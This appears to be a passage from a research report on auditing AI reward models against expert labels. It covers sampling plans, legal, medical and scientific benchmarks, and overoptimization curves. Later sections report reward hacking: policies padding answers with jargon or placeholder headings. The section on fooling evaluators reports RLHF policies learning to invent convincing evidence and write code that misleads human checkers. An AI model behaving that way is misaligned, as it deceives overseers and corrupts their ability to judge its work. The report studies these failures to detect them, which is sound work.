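Assigning more labels to groups where the judge was uncertain was riskier. It cut the error by 49.5% for one system and raised it by 71.7% for another. For the second system, the judge was almost certain about the answers in the highest-scoring group, so the rule reduced that group's labels from 25 to five. But people approved only 77% of those answers, so the group needed more labels than it got. An auditor can guard against this by setting a minimum number of labels for every group.

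Liu and colleagues also tried spending a fifth of the budget on a pilot to learn where labels were most useful. A cautious version, which moved only halfway toward the allocation based on the pilot, lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems but helped in only one of eight tests on preference data. Its 95% intervals contained the true value as little as 88% of the time. An active sampling method called RobustASI beat the simple stratified average for only four of the 19 systems.

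A way of allocating labels can improve most estimates and still lead to worse decisions. At 250 labels per system, uncertainty-based allocation improved the estimates for 13 systems but picked the wrong system as best in 2.8% of simulations, compared with 0.9% under proportional sampling.

These datasets did not use expert panels, and few audits can label a quarter of their pool. With fewer labels, ten groups may be too many. There is still a strong case for starting with proportional sampling in a few groups, because it needs no pilot and no fitted correction.

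Some methods accept a little bias in return for less random error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the judge's error rates along with the model's failure rate, and restricts those error rates to a plausible range. When used with strata, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) chooses a subset to label on which the judge agrees with other AI models about as much as it does on the whole pool. It needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with people's, saving up to $1,041.67 on a medical dataset. These methods are useful during development but harder to defend in a final audit, because other models may share the judge's mistakes and the auditor can't easily tell how large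 the bias is.

### A preregistered audit plan

An auditor who chooses the analysis after seeing the labels can, even without meaning to, pick the one that flatters the reward model. Preregistration prevents this by fixing the plan in a dated public document before any expert starts work. For advice about everyday medicines, the plan could look like this:

1. State the claim. For example, the reward model agrees with a randomly chosen family doctor on more than 70% of pairs, where the question is which answer a patient could more safely follow. Specify where the patients' questions come from, which policy writes the answers, and how ties count.
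2. Freeze the reward model, the LLM judge and the judge's prompt. Build one pair of answers from each of 5,000 questions, and run the judge on every pair in both orders.
3. Choose the sample size. If the judge turns out to be right 88% of the time, about 320 stratified pairs give an 80% chance of excluding 70% when the true accuracy is 75%. If it turns out to be useless, the auditor needs about 590. A cautious auditor budgets for a judge somewhere in between, say 450 pairs.
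4. Sort the pool into five groups, from pairs where the judge firmly agrees with the reward model to pairs where it firmly disagrees. Set each group's quota in proportion to its size, with some extra for the most disputed group and at least 30 pairs in every group. Draw the pairs at random and record their weights.
5. Recruit about 30 physicians and assign the pairs to them at random. Collect one label on each pair, plus three more from different physicians on a random 50, for a total of 600 labels. That is 20 labels, or a little over two hours' work, for each physician.
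6. Fix the main analysis. Average the labels on each pair, then take the weighted average across groups. Compute the interval by repeatedly resampling both physicians and pairs, after checking on an older, fully labeled dataset that intervals of this kind contain the true value about 95% of the time.
7. If the audit compares several reward models, list the comparisons in advance, test all of them on the same pairs and correct for the number of comparisons. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, offer a method for ranking many models from such choices, with or without a judge.
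8. Keep the results hidden until all the labels are in. If the plan allows a second round of labeling, state what would trigger it and how the analysis will account for it.
9. Publish the accuracy with its interval, the results for each group, the number of ties, the noise ceiling estimated from the 50 pairs with four labels, and any departure from the plan. Only then read the misses and look for explanations, and label those explanations as exploratory.

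## How have reward models scored against experts so far?

In published tests, the best prompted language model agreed with 87% of the choices that law students had checked, and the best scalar reward model agreed with 78%. The same reward model did little better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas a scientist would rate higher. Scores in medicine range from 43% to 86%, depending on the judge and on which doctors supplied the labels. These tests don't isolate the effect of crowd labels, because none compares a reward model trained on crowd labels with an otherwise identical one trained on expert labels.

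### Chinese law

LegalRewardBench, the test by Huang and colleagues, covers 41 kinds of task, including reciting statutes, predicting prison sentences and drafting indictments. About 30 language models wrote the answers, and annotators with legal training turned each question's reference answer into a rubric. The researchers used simple rules to score the recited statutes and predicted sentences. For example, a predicted sentence lost one point out of 100 for each month it was off. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the other tasks, which account for about 86% of the final pairs of answers. Five master's students in law then spent 560 hours checking the pairs, and the researchers kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic score.

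| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted judge | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted judge | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | Scalar reward model | 78.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | Prompted judge | 75.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar reward model | 70.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompted judge | 67.4% |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Llama 3.1 8B) | Scalar reward model | 67.0% |

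Reward training made less difference here than the choice of base model. The older Skywork model, which was trained on 80,000 pairs according to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), did no better than its Llama base model. Liu and colleagues trained the V2 models on 26 million pairs, and these models scored two to four points higher than their base models did when simply prompted. But the Qwen base was eight points ahead of the Llama base before any reward training. This probably explains why the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 wins on Chinese law while the Llama version wins on a general benchmark.

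The scores are probably too high because Huang and colleagues dropped every pair on which Gemini and a student disagreed. Gemini's scores therefore match every remaining label they helped produce. Other language models that tend to make the same mistakes benefit too, because many of the pairs that would have exposed those mistakes are gone. Huang and colleagues did check whether judges favored answers they had written themselves, and found that judges chose their own answers less often than those answers were labeled better. This rules out that kind of favoritism but doesn't correct for the dropped pairs.

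Length may also have helped. The preferred answers were a third longer on average, and nearly twice as long on tasks such as predicting sentences and judgments.

In a blind check of 5% of the pairs, two annotators agreed 79% of the time, or 84% without ties. These figures are not a fair basis for calling Claude's 87% superhuman, because agreement between two people is usually below the noise ceiling and the filter had removed pairs that a language model was likely to get wrong. Annotators agreed 96% of the time on legal writing, where they could read Gemini's reasons for its scores, and 65% of the time on legal analysis, where they could not. Seeing the same explanation may have led them to the same choice, though the samples were small.

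Many of the judges' errors seem to come from a lack of legal knowledge. When Huang and colleagues added the reference answer to the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7's score rose from 86.9% to 91.8% and Qwen3 14B's from 77.8% to 86.1%. Part of this gain was inevitable because the labels came from rubrics based on those answers. Prompting the judges to write their own rubric first did not help consistently, and Kimi K2.5's score fell by almost nine points. The researchers suspect that the models wrote generic criteria, such as clarity, and missed the specific legal issue.

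Training on legal pairs had mixed results. Huang and colleagues built 39,000 pairs from exam questions and other legal data, with GPT-5.2 scoring the answers against references. A scalar reward model trained on these pairs from Qwen3 8B reached 73.0%, worse than prompting Qwen3 8B directly, while a generative one reached 79.0%. With the older Qwen2.5 7B, the pattern reversed, and scalar training gained about seven points. So developers can't assume that legal data alone will produce a good legal reward model, at least when another language model supplies the labels.

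Huang and colleagues had Qwen3 4B write four answers to each of 100 legal questions, then had ten models each pick the best one. Models that scored higher on LegalRewardBench almost always picked better answers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Claude Opus 4.5's picks scored 54.3 on average, compared with 51.0 for taking a single answer and 50.9 for the older Skywork model's picks.

### Victorian criminal law

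A different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, appeared a month earlier in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026). It tests whether a reward model prefers answers that the supplied documents support. When the relevant passage is missing, the right answer is to say that the evidence is insufficient. Franzone, Noël and colleagues started from 100 expert-written questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, varied the documents, and had four open models answer, which gave 1,220 pairs.

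GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, labeled these answers by comparing them with the documents and an expert-written reference answer, and no lawyer judged them. Labels from other language models put about 92% of pairs in the same order, but those models could make the same mistakes. Franzone and colleagues call for validation by legal experts.

Before further training, Ministral 8B scored 59.3% on the 156 test pairs and Gemma 2 2B scored 61.8%. Training on the original legal pairs added less than three points. When the researchers rewrote answers to make the preferred and rejected ones closer in length, the gain rose to about 20 points, and the best version of Ministral reached 84.9%. Refusals are shorter than invented answers, so the models may have learned more about length than about evidence from the original pairs.

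The trained Ministral model also improved on US legal questions with known answers, a check that does not depend on an LLM's labels. Its accuracy rose from 54% to 70% on yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, but only from 56% to 61% on bar exam questions, a gain well within the margin of error. The model seems to have become better at checking a claim against a text, which is only part of what a lawyer does when grading legal advice.

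### Medicine

*Med-RewardBench* tests judges on 1,026 questions about medical images. Its researchers kept only questions that fewer than three of five small models could answer, to favor hard ones. They collected answers from 12 models and drew two at random for each question. Random drawing avoids the filter that inflated the judges' scores in Chinese law, but it also produces some pairs of similar quality. Three general practitioners then picked the better answer on six dimensions, including accuracy and overall quality.

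The open models with up to 13 billion parameters scored between 51% and 65%, and HuatuoGPT-Vision, a model built for medicine, barely beat chance. These were prompted models from 2023 to 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current judges can do. There is also little evidence of how reliable the doctors were. *Med-RewardBench* reports that at least two of the three agreed on all 84 uncertain cases, but this is guaranteed when three people choose between two answers. It also reports that all three often agreed, which is more informative.

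A text-only test gave very different results for two groups of doctors. In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, CLR-voyance-8B, to answer questions about hospital patients, such as whether to change a drug's dose. Two orthopedic surgeons compared its answers on spine cases with those of GPT-5 and two other models, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Two family physicians did the same for obesity cases. The researchers then tested five prompted judges on the pairs of answers where both doctors in a group had made the same choice.

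| Judge | Accuracy, spine | Accuracy, obesity | Kappa, spine | Kappa, obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

MedGemma scored 78.4% on the spine cases, but its kappa is slightly below zero, so it agreed with the surgeons no more than chance would predict. The surgeons preferred CLR-voyance-8B in 86% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model it was compared with. A rule that always picked CLR-voyance-8B would probably have beaten all five judges. An auditor can avoid misleading scores like this by drawing pairs from many models, so that no single model wins most of them, and by reporting how well such a simple rule would do.

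GPT-5 did worst in both groups partly because it chose its own answer every time it judged one against CLR-voyance-8B's. The doctors' comments suggest that the two groups wanted different things. The surgeons valued exhaustive answers, and one called an omission negligence. The family physicians wanted the conclusion first and objected to ordering every possible test. A reward model could therefore score well against one group and poorly against the other, though with two doctors in each, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from their specialties or from the individuals.

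The judges' scores were much closer together when they checked answers against one criterion at a time. In the same study, Qwen3 32B, MedGemma, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 all matched the physicians' verdicts on 74% to 77% of criteria. In *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 matched experts 93.2% of the time on criteria for medical answers. Licensed physicians checked every answer in the paper's 795-question benchmark against its rubric and reached a weighted kappa of 0.88, far above what doctors usually achieve when they choose between answers. Specific criteria clearly help, but GPT-4.1 scored 77% in one study and 93% in the other, so a judge that does well on one set of medical criteria still needs testing on the next.

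A high score against doctors' choices would not establish that a reward model favors safe answers. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians made 26,804 choices and also rated the answers. GPT-OSS-120B had the highest preference score, but 18% of its harmlessness ratings indicated a clinically meaningful problem, compared with 5% for DeepSeek-Chat, which ranked third. The models did not all answer the same questions, so these percentages are not a fair safety ranking. However, features such as length, clarity and completeness explained slightly more of the clinicians' choices than their own ratings of accuracy and harmlessness did. A reward model could therefore score well by learning those features instead of accuracy and harmlessness.

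### Science

The largest test so far uses scientists' judgments, and it is the only one here in which researchers trained reward models on large numbers of human experts' own ratings. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to judge AI-generated hypotheses on the problems they had studied. The 6,749 scientists who responded each rated up to five hypotheses for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. The researchers converted each scientist's ratings into pairs, held out 5,000 pairs for testing and trained Qwen3 14B on others.

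| Accuracy | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3 8B) | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Trained on biologists' ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |

The same Skywork model scored 78% in Chinese law, where its task was easier because most legal questions have a definite answer and the researchers had selected pairs with a clear gap in quality. In the science test, it had to choose between plausible but untested ideas.

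A general reward model is also poorly suited to this test. Scientists rated ideas resembling their own as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. If a reward model gives each idea a single score for overall quality, it can't match both the feasibility and novelty rankings. Its 49% on novelty may therefore mean only that it was measuring something else. The prompted judges, including Deep Research, an AI agent that searches the web, tended to give every idea a similar, moderately good rating, which often leaves no clear winner.

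Bao and colleagues compare their trained models with human peer reviewers, who agreed 61% of the time on which of two conference submissions was better. The models did better on all three questions, but the comparison is loose because the reviewers were judging finished papers, often in computer science, while the scientists were judging short hypotheses about their own work. A closer comparison would need a second scientist to rate the same hypotheses. Without that second rating, the noise ceiling is unknown, and 69% could be close to it or well below it.

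The ratings also reflect personal taste. Scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled their own. More highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas in general, even though they did not rate the quality of those ideas lower. A reward model trained on such labels may predict very well what scientists like without being any better at predicting which hypotheses will turn out to be true. Checking whether it is better at this requires running the experiments.

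Prompted judges did somewhat better on full research proposals. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 active researchers cast more than 6,000 votes on AI-written proposals without knowing which system wrote each one. Fourteen LLM judges matched the researchers' overall preferences with a "soft accuracy" of 59.5% to 72.6%, mostly in the low to mid 60s. Feasibility was the hardest quality to judge, and only three of the 14 exceeded 60% on it, perhaps because feasibility often depends on practical knowledge that a proposal leaves out, such as how long an experiment takes.

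### Code

No published test appears to compare a trained reward model with maintainers or senior engineers on the same pairs of code changes. One reason may be that automated tests are a cheaper standard. They can show whether code gives the right output, which the programmers in the CriticGPT study found hard to tell by reading. But they don't show whether a change is easy to maintain or fits the rest of a project, which is where a maintainer's judgment matters most.

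The closest substitute for an expert's judgment is a maintainer's decision to accept or reject a change. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster. In 40 pairs, each with one accepted and one rejected fix, an LLM judge picked the accepted fix more often than was possible using any of the simple measurements. Choosing the fix with the larger share of deleted lines, for example, was right for 24 of the 40 pairs. The researchers take this as evidence that a careful reader can see the difference, but caution that it doesn't show how often maintainers read that carefully.

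Maintainers' decisions to accept or reject code changes are attractive to an auditor because maintainers make them anyway, and the decisions have real consequences for their projects. But a maintainer may reject good code because someone else has already fixed the problem or because nobody has time to review it. An auditor would need to read the discussion of each rejected change and leave out those rejected for reasons unrelated to the quality of the code.

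*CodeFuse-CR-Bench* (2025) tests a trained reward model on written code reviews rather than code. The model distinguished good reviews from bad ones with 75.0% accuracy. The researchers tested it on a randomly held-out tenth of the paper's dataset, so the training and test labels came from the same source and could share the same biases.

### The missing comparison with crowd labels

To isolate the effect of crowd labels, researchers would have to train the same model twice on the same pairs, once with crowd labels and once with expert labels, and test both versions against other experts.

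The science study comes close in one respect, because its reward models learned from experts and did much better than general ones. But they had a larger base model than Skywork's and were trained on the task being tested. Non-scientists' ratings of the same hypotheses might have taught Qwen3 14B some of the same things, such as what a hypothesis in biology usually looks like. The 14-point average advantage therefore combines the benefits of expert labels and training on the task.

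A study of counseling has a similar gap. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compares reward models trained only on general preferences with models also trained on counseling pairs. Its best model matched 98.1% of the counseling test labels. However, those labels were synthetic, and two psychotherapists who checked 200 of them agreed with 92% and 85%. If those 200 pairs are typical, the model would agree with the therapists on 87% to 90% of pairs on average. This is still a strong result, but the comparison shows the value of counseling data without testing whether therapist labels add anything.

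The data for a proper experiment already exists. MultiPref is a public dataset of 10,461 pairs of AI answers. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), each pair has two labels from ordinary crowd workers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field. A researcher could train one reward model on the crowd's labels and another on the experts', keeping everything else the same.

Several studies have used MultiPref for other purposes. *ResponseRank* picks one of the four labels at random to imitate ordinary data collection. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) combines all four into the share of annotators who preferred each answer. Zhang and colleagues compared reward models trained on the majority label with those trained on every label. *RE-PO* (2025) comes closest, by estimating how reliable each of the 227 annotators is and giving the less reliable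 ones less weight. It found that most were reliable but a sizable minority were less so. But it estimates reliability from the labels themselves, so an expert who correctly rejects a popular mistake could look unreliable.

MultiPref is large enough to detect a fairly small difference in accuracy between crowd-trained and expert-trained reward models. Suppose a researcher holds out 2,000 pairs and 1,500 remain after removing ties. If the two models disagree on 20% of those, the difference in their accuracy would have a margin of error of about 2.3 points, which is small enough to detect a five-point gap but not a one-point gap.

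Interpreting the result would be harder. Annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of the pairs, so noise would put a fairly low ceiling on both models' scores. Many of the prompts also require no expertise, such as a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and a request for a refried beans recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". A graduate degree gives an annotator no special authority on these prompts, so the two models should do about equally well. The researcher would have to pick out the technical questions in advance and compare the models on those, which would leave fewer pairs and a wider margin of error.

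## What happens when a policy is trained hard against the reward model?

When a policy is trained against a reward model, its answers usually improve at first. With more training, they may get worse even as the reward model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers does not predict when this will happen, because training pushes the policy toward the answers that the reward model scores highest, including those it overrates. The direct test is to have experts judge the policy's answers at several stages of training. The closest experiments so far used language models or answer keys instead of experts.

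### Two reward models with the same accuracy

Suppose a policy's answers are spread evenly from worst to best, and two reward models both score every answer in the better half above every answer in the worse half. Reward model A ranks the better half in reverse order, and reward model B reverses the worse half. Each is wrong only when both answers in a pair come from the half it reverses. That happens in a quarter of random pairs, so an audit of such pairs would give both models an accuracy of 75%.

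They behave very differently in best-of-n selection. The table shows the average quality of the selected answer, as a percentile of the policy's ordinary answers:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Selected by A | Selected by B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 66 | 78 |
| 16 | 56 | 94 |
| 64 | 52 | 98 |

Selecting answers with A helps at first because it removes the worse half. But A gives its highest score to an answer of roughly median quality, so choosing from more answers eventually undoes nearly all of the gain.

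*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that a reward model's accuracy matters most among the best answers. In the idealized form of reinforcement learning it analyzes, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the top-scoring tenth of the starting policy's answers makes up 63% of what the trained policy writes. The bottom half makes up less than 1%, so mistakes within that half hardly matter.

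The proof assumes that the reward depends only on an answer's true quality, which rules out a reward model that overrates fluent wrong answers. In practice, the outcome depends on the reward model's accuracy among the answers it scores highest, whether or not they are good. Suppose 1% of a policy's answers are bad but contain something that always earns the top score. These answers appear in only about 2% of random pairs, so they can lower pairwise accuracy by at most two points. Yet best-of-64 sampling would select one of them 47% of the time.

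Some reward model errors never cause true quality to decline. If true quality follows a normal distribution and the reward model adds independent normal noise of the same variance, its pairwise accuracy is again 75%. On average, half of any gain in score is then a gain in true quality, however hard the policy is optimized. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a simpler case, a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount and still ranks them all correctly.

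Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the question alone. Rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preferences on 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, so 40.3% is not necessarily worse than guessing. When GPT-4.1 refined the rubrics by comparing several excellent answers, accuracy rose by 7.6 points on the stronger model's pairs and 3.6 points on the weaker model's. A policy trained on the refined medical rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, up from 21.7% with the originals, and its performance began to decline later. This fits the theory, but accuracy improved on both kinds of pairs, and GPT-4.1 was both the rubric writer and the judge.

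An auditor can sample many answers to each question and have experts compare some of those the reward model scores highest. The auditor should report the reward model's accuracy on these pairs separately, since it may be much lower than on random pairs.

### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored them.

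They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by KL divergence. For each answer the new policy gives, take the natural logarithm of how many times more likely it has become, then average over the new policy's answers. For best-of-n selection they used the formula

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Best-of-64 therefore has a KL divergence of ln 64 − 63/64, or about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Selected answers are typically about 24 times as likely as before selection. The divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 10 nats at n = 60,000. Wahi notes that the formula is strictly an upper bound.

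Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in gold score, R, followed two curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α reflects how quickly the policy improves at first, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) reflects how strongly the proxy's errors pull the score back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. In terms of KL divergence, the peak comes a quarter of the way to the point where the gain has disappeared for best-of-n, and about 14% of the way for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

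Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that point, and had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

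An auditor can't use these curves to set one safe distance for every method. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n did for a similar improvement, so a distance of 3.2 nats isn't equivalent across the two methods. Wahi also points out that a policy can move far in a direction where the reward model is accurate, or exploit an error very close to its starting point.

The larger limitation is that the gold standard was itself a reward model. The experiment shows where a proxy departs from the gold model but doesn't measure how the gold model differs from what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. If crowd raters tend to prefer fluent wrong answers, a gold model trained on their choices may score them highly too. A policy that learned to write such answers would then appear to be improving, while experts could see a decline in quality much earlier than the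 gold curve suggests.

Later studies have extended the curves but kept models as the standard. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4's choices served as the gold standard there. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters to study the effect of more training data. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

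√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. By this rule, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million would double the distance worth moving but raise the gain by only about 41%. Their theory allows for random labeling errors but not systematic ones. More crowd labels would therefore let a policy move further toward what the crowd prefers, even where the crowd is wrong.

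### Running the experiment with experts

Best-of-n is the easiest method to start with because it needs no training. The policy generates 256 answers to each question, and the reward model scores them all. The auditor then takes the highest-scoring answer among the first 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. If the same answer wins at more than one value of n, the experts only need to judge it once. For reinforcement learning, the auditor saves copies of the policy (checkpoints) at regular intervals and has each one answer the same new questions.

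Experts compare each of these answers with one from the starting policy. The auditor shuffles the answers and hides which checkpoint or value of n produced them. Experts may still recognize heavily trained answers by their style, but shuffling prevents them from following the policy's progress. Different experts should judge different versions of the same question, since someone who has already worked out the right answer will find the next version easier to judge.

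The auditor then plots the experts' preference and the reward model's score against the amount of optimization. If the experts' preference falls while the score rises, the policy has probably passed its best point. But luck alone can create a peak, just as it can make the best of several saved reward models look too accurate. If ten checkpoints all truly beat the starting policy 60% of the time and experts judge 100 pairs for each, the highest measured win rate will be about seven points too high on average.

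To guard against this, the auditor can use the first round of labels only to pick a checkpoint as the likely peak. Experts then compare that checkpoint with the final one on new questions. If they truly prefer the earlier checkpoint 57% of the time, about 400 labels give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At $17.50 per label, the physician rate used earlier, the second round would cost $7,000.

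### What has stood in for the experts

The closest experiment in medicine used criteria written by physicians, but no physician judged the answers. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards from GPT-4o mini, which checked the policy's answers against medical rubrics. Every 20 training steps, they tested the policy on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 questions from HealthBench. GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers.

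Claude's and GPT-4o mini's scores rose together at first. Claude's then peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o mini's rose to 72%. In a similar experiment with science questions, Claude's score fell much further, from 67.5% to about 46%.

Both judges used the same criteria, so the growing gap came from how they applied them. At step 600 on the medical questions, GPT-4o mini accepted a criterion that Claude rejected in 41.5% of paired verdicts, while the reverse happened in 2.5%. If Claude had been too strict by a constant amount, its score would not have peaked and fallen. But Claude could have become stricter as the style of the answers changed, which is one reason to repeat the test with physicians. They would probably notice some of the changes, since late answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

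Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by hiding a random half of each rubric's criteria at every training step, so that a shortcut satisfying one criterion was not always rewarded. The average score late in training rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, although the peak scores barely changed. These results come from one training run per setting.

A legal experiment produced a larger collapse, but it is weaker evidence about learned reward models because its reward was handmade. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, average citations per answer rose from 0.06 to 0.61 and legal terms from 0.09 to 1.08, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

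Most of that drop came from missing answers. The prompt required a "yes" or "no" at the end, but the policy learned to write until it reached the 256-token limit. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Of the roughly 35 responses that still had one, 65.7% were correct, compared with 55.6% before training, but 35 responses are too few to show whether legal reasoning changed. A lawyer would have spotted the missing answers immediately. The experiment supports Wahi's warning about distance, because accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, while the KL divergence was still below 0.01 nats.

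*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) came closest to the full procedure of checking a policy against an expert during training, but it used a strong language model as the expert. Claude Opus 4.1 was the expert when Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 was the expert when Claude Haiku 4.5 planned AI alignment experiments. In the simplest version, the policy's base model scored the policy's answers, and the researchers checked the expert's score every 50 to 100 steps.

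During training against the reward model, the expert's score rose and then fell within a few hundred steps. Even at the checkpoint just before the decline, the policy had gained only 8% as much in stories and 39% as much in research plans as a policy trained directly on the expert's scores.

The results were much better when the researchers kept updating the reward model with the expert's written critiques of the policy's latest answers. This recovered about 80% of the possible improvement in stories, using up to 20 times fewer expert judgments than direct training, and all of the possible improvement in research plans, using 10 times fewer. When they updated a scalar reward model with only the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized against it within 200 steps of every update.

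Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between the reward model's scores and the expert's. It fell during training, and sometimes the expert's score declined while the correlation was still positive. So neither a good correlation at the start nor a positive one later guarantees that the expert's score will keep rising. The researchers used about 100 expert judgments to check for a decline, which would cost $1,750 at the physician rate, but needed around 1,000, which would cost $17,500, to measure the correlation well. Real experts might also disagree with each other more than one model's repeated gradings did, which typically varied by only four or five points out of 100.

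### Can a trained policy fool its evaluators?

An expert curve that keeps rising is good news only if the experts can still recognize wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one policy to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, using two reward models in separate runs. They trained another to write programs, rewarding it for passing the two easiest tests.

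Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each story answer. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it. None of them knew whether an answer came from before or after training. The table shows how often they approved a wrong answer:

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
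|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first case and 18.3 in the last, while the policies became barely more accurate. These figures cover only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. The trained story policy invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming policy wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

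Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined how the story policies had been trained and concluded, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, that bugs had made the setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. The code cut the stories, which averaged about 5,000 tokens, to 482, so the policy usually lacked the text it needed to determine the right answer. The reward models received none of the story, so they could reward an argument only for how convincing it sounded. When Chandna et al. reran the original code, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

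They repaired the setup with the general reward model by giving both the policy and the reward model the full story. They also switched to a newer policy model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose with the reward during training, reaching about 70%. When they removed the story information again but kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text alone therefore can't explain the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming policy, though they found the code had also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

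In reply, the original researchers said that many training systems cut long inputs, though leading labs had the resources not to. They had deliberately withheld the stories from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long text. This is reasonable to study, since crowd raters often judge claims they can't verify, but the original paper did not mention the choice. Its human evaluators had the story, and without it the reward model could not learn even the checks those people were able to make.

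The measured increases in false positives are still valid for the policies that people judged. But they are weak evidence that ordinary training would produce similar policies, and they don't show how well specialists with more time would have judged the answers. An auditor can find out by including questions with settled answers at every checkpoint and counting how often the experts approve a wrong answer. If that rate rises during training, part of the experts' growing preference for the policy's answers may come from the policy becoming more persuasive.

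## Can experts helped by AI serve as the reference standard?

Experts who see an AI's critique, answer or evidence while judging can be more accurate than unaided experts and still be a worse standard for auditing a reward model. If the AI and the reward model make the same mistake and the expert accepts it, the audit marks the reward model as correct. An auditor can rely on assisted experts only after measuring how often this happens, which requires some pairs with settled answers.

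### What unaided experts miss

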